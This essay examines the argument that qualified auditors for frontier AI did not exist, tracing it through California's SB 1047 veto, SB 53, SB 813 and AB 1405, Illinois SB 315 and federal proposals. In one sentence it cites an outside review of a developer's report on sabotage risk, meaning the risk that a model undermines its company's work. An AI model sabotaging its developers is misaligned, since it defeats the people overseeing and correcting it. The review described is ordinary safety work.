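*Frontier AI Auditing* is the best evidence on how the field developed. It describes the field as of December 2025, the month before SB 1047's audits would have begun. Its contributors, who include Ball, come from METR, Apollo Research, several universities and other organizations. Many work for groups that assess AI systems or promote auditing, so they have an interest in seeing the field grow, but their account of it is unflattering.

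They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. They write that auditing in this sense "does not yet exist". Most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. Evaluators mainly studied what models can do and how they tend to behave, and paid comparatively little attention to how companies manage risk. Assessments were one-off and voluntary, involved only a few developers, and depended on the developers' goodwill.

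Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues consider this the highest level that current practice reaches. For the most advanced developers, they recommend the second level as a near-term goal, which requires more access to confidential information and a broader look at the company. They consider the third and fourth levels infeasible for now. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

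They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, the risk that an AI model would undermine the company's work, among the first audits at the first level. They also mention an outside review of the safety work behind OpenAI's release of its gpt-oss models. Both cases show that developers had begun to let outsiders examine their reasoning as well as their models, though neither was an audit of compliance with a law.

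These findings support the supply argument, but they do not show that SB 1047's audits would have been impossible. The bill required less than the paper's definition because it gave auditors a right to documents but did not require them to test the model. It did require them to assess the company's internal controls, which goes beyond the first assurance level. In early 2026, a developer could probably have found an accounting firm to examine its records and controls, and a few specialists to comment on its tests. It would have had much more trouble finding one organization with a track record of doing both.

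By mid-2026, opinion about auditors had changed more than the evidence about how many there were. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic argued in March 2024 that companies, governments and researchers should develop outside testing through trial and error, because nobody knew yet what would work. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed requiring developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. It evidently thought that suitable evaluators existed or could be ready soon, although its proposal also called for steps to grow the field.

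According to an analysis from the California Legislature, the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechCA argued that AB 1405, the bill to register AI auditors, would impose audits before qualified auditors existed. This criticism was partly misplaced. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed applied only to audits that another state law required, so it would have set conditions for auditors without requiring any new audits.

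SB 813, the companion bill on AI audit standards, dealt with auditors' uneven skill by dividing the work. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill in July 2026, ordinary AI auditors would check whether a system complied with state law, and state-designated auditors with proven expertise would judge whether it went well beyond the legal minimum. The bill also put the president of the state's accountancy board, or a delegate, on the commission that would write the standards.

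## The objection's part in the veto and in later laws

Opponents of SB 1047 rarely raised the missing-auditor objection in the last weeks before the veto, and Newsom did not use it in his veto message. The objection mattered much more in 2025 and 2026, when California lawmakers tried to add audits to other bills and kept hearing that the auditors did not exist yet.

### The campaign before the veto

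The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* went to legislators on August 23, 2024, five days before the Assembly voted. The chamber and its allies argued mainly about liability and did not mention auditors. They compared the developer of a model to an engine designer who must guarantee that nobody will ever build a dangerous car around the engine. They argued that such liability would stop developers from releasing large models openly. They also opposed the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, called for a national approach, and complained that the bill equated a model's size with its risk.

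Two weeks later, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and 13 other groups asked Newsom for a veto, with nearly the same arguments and a warning about lost tax revenue. They too left out audits, and they suggested that California could instead build on "the safety standards that were just released" by the U.S. AI Safety Institute. A week earlier, SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association had told Newsom that standards for measuring the risk did not exist. The Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce signed the September letter a month after complaining that federal guidance did not exist. These positions don't strictly conflict, because the Institute had published draft advice for developers, which is not a way to measure risk. But the business groups did not consistently tell Newsom that standards were missing.

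The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) was mostly worried that the bill would duplicate federal work and deter small businesses from using open-source models. Its letter and the two from the California coalition make a useful comparison with Newsom's stated reasons:

| Argument | California coalition, August 23 and September 6 | U.S. Chamber, August 22 | Newsom, September 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers would be liable for other people's misuse | Yes | No | No |
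| The bill would deter open-source models | Yes | Yes | No |
| The shutdown duty is unreasonable | Yes | No | No |
| The federal government should lead | Yes | Yes | Rejected |
| Size and cost are poor measures of risk | Yes | No | Yes |
| There are no auditors to do the work | No | No | No |

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected above all to the bill's thresholds. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted regulation to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities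 were developing, and to adapt as they changed.

Newsom's veto message does not contain the words "audit" or "auditor". He used the word "standards" only to complain that the bill's were too stringent, which is almost the opposite of complaining that standards were missing. He mentioned the Board of Frontier Models, but not its power to approve the audit rules. He used the phrase "false sense of security" about the bill's focus on large models, though it would also suit a poor audit.

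Newsom came closest to the objection in a passage on federal work. He noted that the U.S. AI Safety Institute was still developing guidance on national security risks, and he called AI "a technology still in its infancy". Lofgren had said the same of the science of AI safety in her August letter. Newsom cited the Institute as an example of regulation based on evidence and never argued that California should wait for it to finish, though a reader could infer that he also thought the standards were immature. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols.

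He also disagreed with opponents who wanted to leave the matter to the federal government, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". His complaint about model size matches one of the coalition's arguments, but it was a common criticism of the bill, so the match doesn't show that he got it from them.

Lofgren, who had made the fullest case that standards were missing, praised the veto the same day. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she wanted a framework based on empirical data and preferred federal action, but did not mention standards or auditors. A year later, the Consumer Technology Association told Newsom that the feasibility of audits had been one of SB 1047's problems. Nothing in Newsom's veto message suggests that this was one of his reasons. He or his staff may have discussed auditors privately,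 but no public document shows that the objection influenced the veto.

### SB 53 and the plan to wait until 2030

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a July 16 hearing, the group's final report in June 2025 called third-party risk assessment "essential for building a more complete evidence base". The report gave three reasons: thousands of outsiders were willing to help, they were more diverse than developers' own teams, and they were independent.

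The working group wanted assessors without commercial or contractual ties to developers, and it called the outside experts whom developers hired "second-party contractors". Under SB 1047, developers would have hired and paid their auditors, so the group was not quite recommending a revival of the bill's audits. The group also wrote mainly about evaluating risks and said less about compliance with a law.

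Commenters on the group's draft in March 2025 raised both halves of the missing-auditor objection. They pointed to an "immature third-party evaluation ecosystem", a lack of evaluation standards, and the difficulty of getting access to models.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was narrower than SB 1047. At first it mainly required large developers to publish and follow safety protocols and report serious incidents, and it did not require audits. The committee's staff called the absence of audits arguably the most significant difference between SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which the New York legislature had just passed with an audit requirement. (New York evidently did not keep that requirement, since DLA Piper counted only Illinois's audit requirement in July 2026.) Wiener agreed to the committee's proposal to add audits to SB 53.

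The new clause addressed the objection in several ways. Audits would not have begun until January 1, 2030, which the staff called a "four-year runway" for the market, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed about 15 months from the date of the veto. The auditor would have assessed whether the developer had substantially complied with its own protocol, so nobody would have had to decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The auditor would also have had to report any promise too vague to check. If a company had promised to test its models "regularly" and had run two tests in a year, the auditor could have reported that the word was unclear without having to decide how many tests were enough.

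The clause also dealt with the shortage of people who understood both compliance and AI. It required each audit to involve at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in the safety of foundation models, and the auditor could employ these experts or hire them under contract. SB 1047 had allowed but not required such teams.

The staff acknowledged doubts about the supply of auditors but argued that government should help create markets that serve the public when ordinary economic forces do not. A fixed date would have helped, because an accounting firm could have hired AI specialists in 2028 knowing that customers would need them in 2030.

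Lawmakers removed the audit clause that summer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a second analysis for a hearing on September 11, lists the removal first among 13 changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The analysis does not name anyone who asked lawmakers to drop the audits. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended. Any of them could have wanted the clause removed because auditors were scarce, audits were expensive, or they disliked outside scrutiny.

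Newsom signed SB 53 later that month, and the law kept two disclosure requirements about third parties. A large developer must describe its approach to using third parties to assess both catastrophic risks and its safeguards against them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarize how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently meet the second requirement by saying so.

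### Building the profession first

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2026 analysis, *SB 813*, describes three other bills from 2025 that, like SB 53, lost the audit requirements in their earlier versions: two on companion chatbots and one on AI in healthcare. At the time, no California law required independent audits of AI systems.

The staff found a possible explanation in a letter opposing AB 1405 from the California Chamber of Commerce and three other trade groups. The groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and asked for auditors with credentials, professional duties and clear standards. From this, the staff concluded that the main obstacle to mandatory audits was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards. One opposition letter is weak evidence of why lawmakers dropped clauses from several other bills.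 But the objection had become part of the case for legislation, since the staff used it to explain why California needed rules for auditors.

Two bills were meant to supply those rules, and together they addressed both halves of the objection. The July version of SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have had a state commission write the standards, and AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have registered the auditors.

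On August 24, lawmakers amended the bill to delete the commission and the duty to write standards, according to the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group. In a letter to McNerney the next day, the group welcomed these changes but still called the bill "premature". It argued that California had not decided which uses of AI needed outside verification, so it was too early to choose the verifiers. It also warned that the state might favor some auditing methods before the field had matured.

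BSA's other main complaint was that the bill was too lax. An organization could win state approval without a minimum level of experience, a record of similar work, recognized accreditation or independently validated methods. This is a good criticism, since customers and courts may trust a firm more because the state has approved it. But an argument for stricter criteria fits poorly with the claim that the state should not set criteria yet.

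BSA's argument about timing also conflicts with the one from the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies. BSA wanted lawmakers to decide where audits were necessary before regulating auditors, while the chamber's coalition wanted a regulated profession before lawmakers required audits. Either order is reasonable on its own, but lawmakers who accepted both arguments could not take either step first.

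Industry was also divided over the two bills. BSA lists OpenAI as a member, but OpenAI supported both, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

Newsom signed both bills on September 9, 2026. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives GovOps until January 1, 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. GovOps must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. An organization may charge those companies market rates, but its fee may not depend on the result of the assessment. This amounts to a form of accreditation, although the details depend on criteria GovOps has yet to write.

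The law does much less about standards. Applicants must tell GovOps which benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and GovOps must convene working groups to help identify standards. GovOps does not have to write a standard defining what counts as passing.

SB 813 also states that no company has to hire one of these organizations or undergo an audit to develop or operate AI. Senator Jerry McNerney said in his office's announcement of the signing, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, that the law carried out one of the main recommendations of Newsom's expert group. The law creates a system for outside assessment, but developers can ignore it. They may have some incentive to take part, because a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm may treat an audit as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence.

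AB 1405 regulates auditors' conduct more than their competence. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may offer or carry out audits of the controls that companies need to comply with state law. Earlier versions would have started registration in 2027. The final law forbids auditors to seek a job with a company while auditing it, whereas earlier versions would have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterward. GovOps can investigate violations and remove auditors from the register. Some of the requirements do not apply to licensed accountants, who already answer to the state's accountancy board.

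Running the register may be expensive for such a small field. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported a GovOps estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the program. If 50 auditors had registered and their fees had covered the whole cost, each would have paid $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The actual fees could be much lower because the estimate also included money from the state's general fund, but voluntary audits might not bring in enough work to justify even a modest fee.

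Newsom also went beyond voluntary measures. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described an order he issued on September 18 as reviving parts of SB 1047. In November, the Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight". Mandatory oversight can mean inspections or reports to the state, so neither announcement requires developers to hire auditors.

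### Requiring audits before the profession is ready

In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster called the first state law to require yearly audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits start about 17 months after the signing, only slightly longer than SB 1047 would have allowed, but auditors had more experience to build on in 2026 than in 2024.

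The Illinois audit resembles SB 1047's in other ways. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the Illinois bill before it became law, the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and the lead auditor must sign the report. Illinois also requires the report to name the people who worked on the audit and to describe their conflicts of interest, their methods and the information they reviewed. These disclosures will help officials spot a weak audit, though they won't ensure that an auditor is competent. If the report on a model's biological risks lists no biologist, for example, the Attorney General can ask who assessed the tests.

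Illinois also gave its auditors an easier job than SB 1047 would have. Its law largely mirrors SB 53, so auditors will mostly check whether developers published a safety framework and followed it. SB 1047 would also have required auditors to judge reasonable care and unreasonable risk. Illinois still relies on "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", few of which exist for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which would both need auditors, supported the bill despite the shortage.

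In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a federal proposal that would require large developers to hire a licensed verification organization twice a year. A federal center would issue the licenses and set rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest. The draft would do more than Illinois's law to keep out incompetent auditors, but it would bring back a problem from the June 2024 version of SB 1047. If the center were slow to license anyone, developers would have nobody they could lawfully hire.

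The White House has set the shortest deadline. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027. As in SB 1047, the auditors come before the standards, though by one month instead of up to a year. The commitments are voluntary, and a company can meet the deadline by hiring an auditor, even if the auditor has not started work. The auditors could spend January learning how the company operates and reading its files, so the one-month gap should do little harm.

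| Measure | Must developers hire an auditor? | Main date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 version | Yes, every year | Audits from January 1, 2030 | Lawmakers removed the clause |
| SB 813 | No | Criteria for designating auditors due January 1, 2028 | Law |
| AB 1405 | No | Registration from January 1, 2029 | Law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | Audits from January 1, 2028 | Law |
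| White House commitments | Only by voluntary agreement | Auditors hired by December 31, 2026 | Six companies have agreed |

Delaying the audits is, in principle, the best of these answers to the objection, because auditors get time to train and know when they will have customers. But a duty that starts more than four years away is easy to remove, because nobody depends on it yet. Firms will also invest only if they believe the date will hold, and the SB 53 clause lasted less than two months.

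California's 2026 laws may raise the quality of auditors but do little to increase their number, because the laws don't guarantee auditors any work. Illinois guarantees the work but has weaker means of ensuring quality. If auditors are scarce, it seems better to start with a mandate that has modest duties, so that auditors can gain experience checking whether developers keep their promises before they have to judge whether those promises are good enough.

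The two states' laws could also help each other. The Illinois law will create paying customers for auditors, some of whom may then seek approval in California. But the timing is poor, because California's criteria are due on January 1, 2028, the day the Illinois audit requirement begins, and California's register may not open until a year later.
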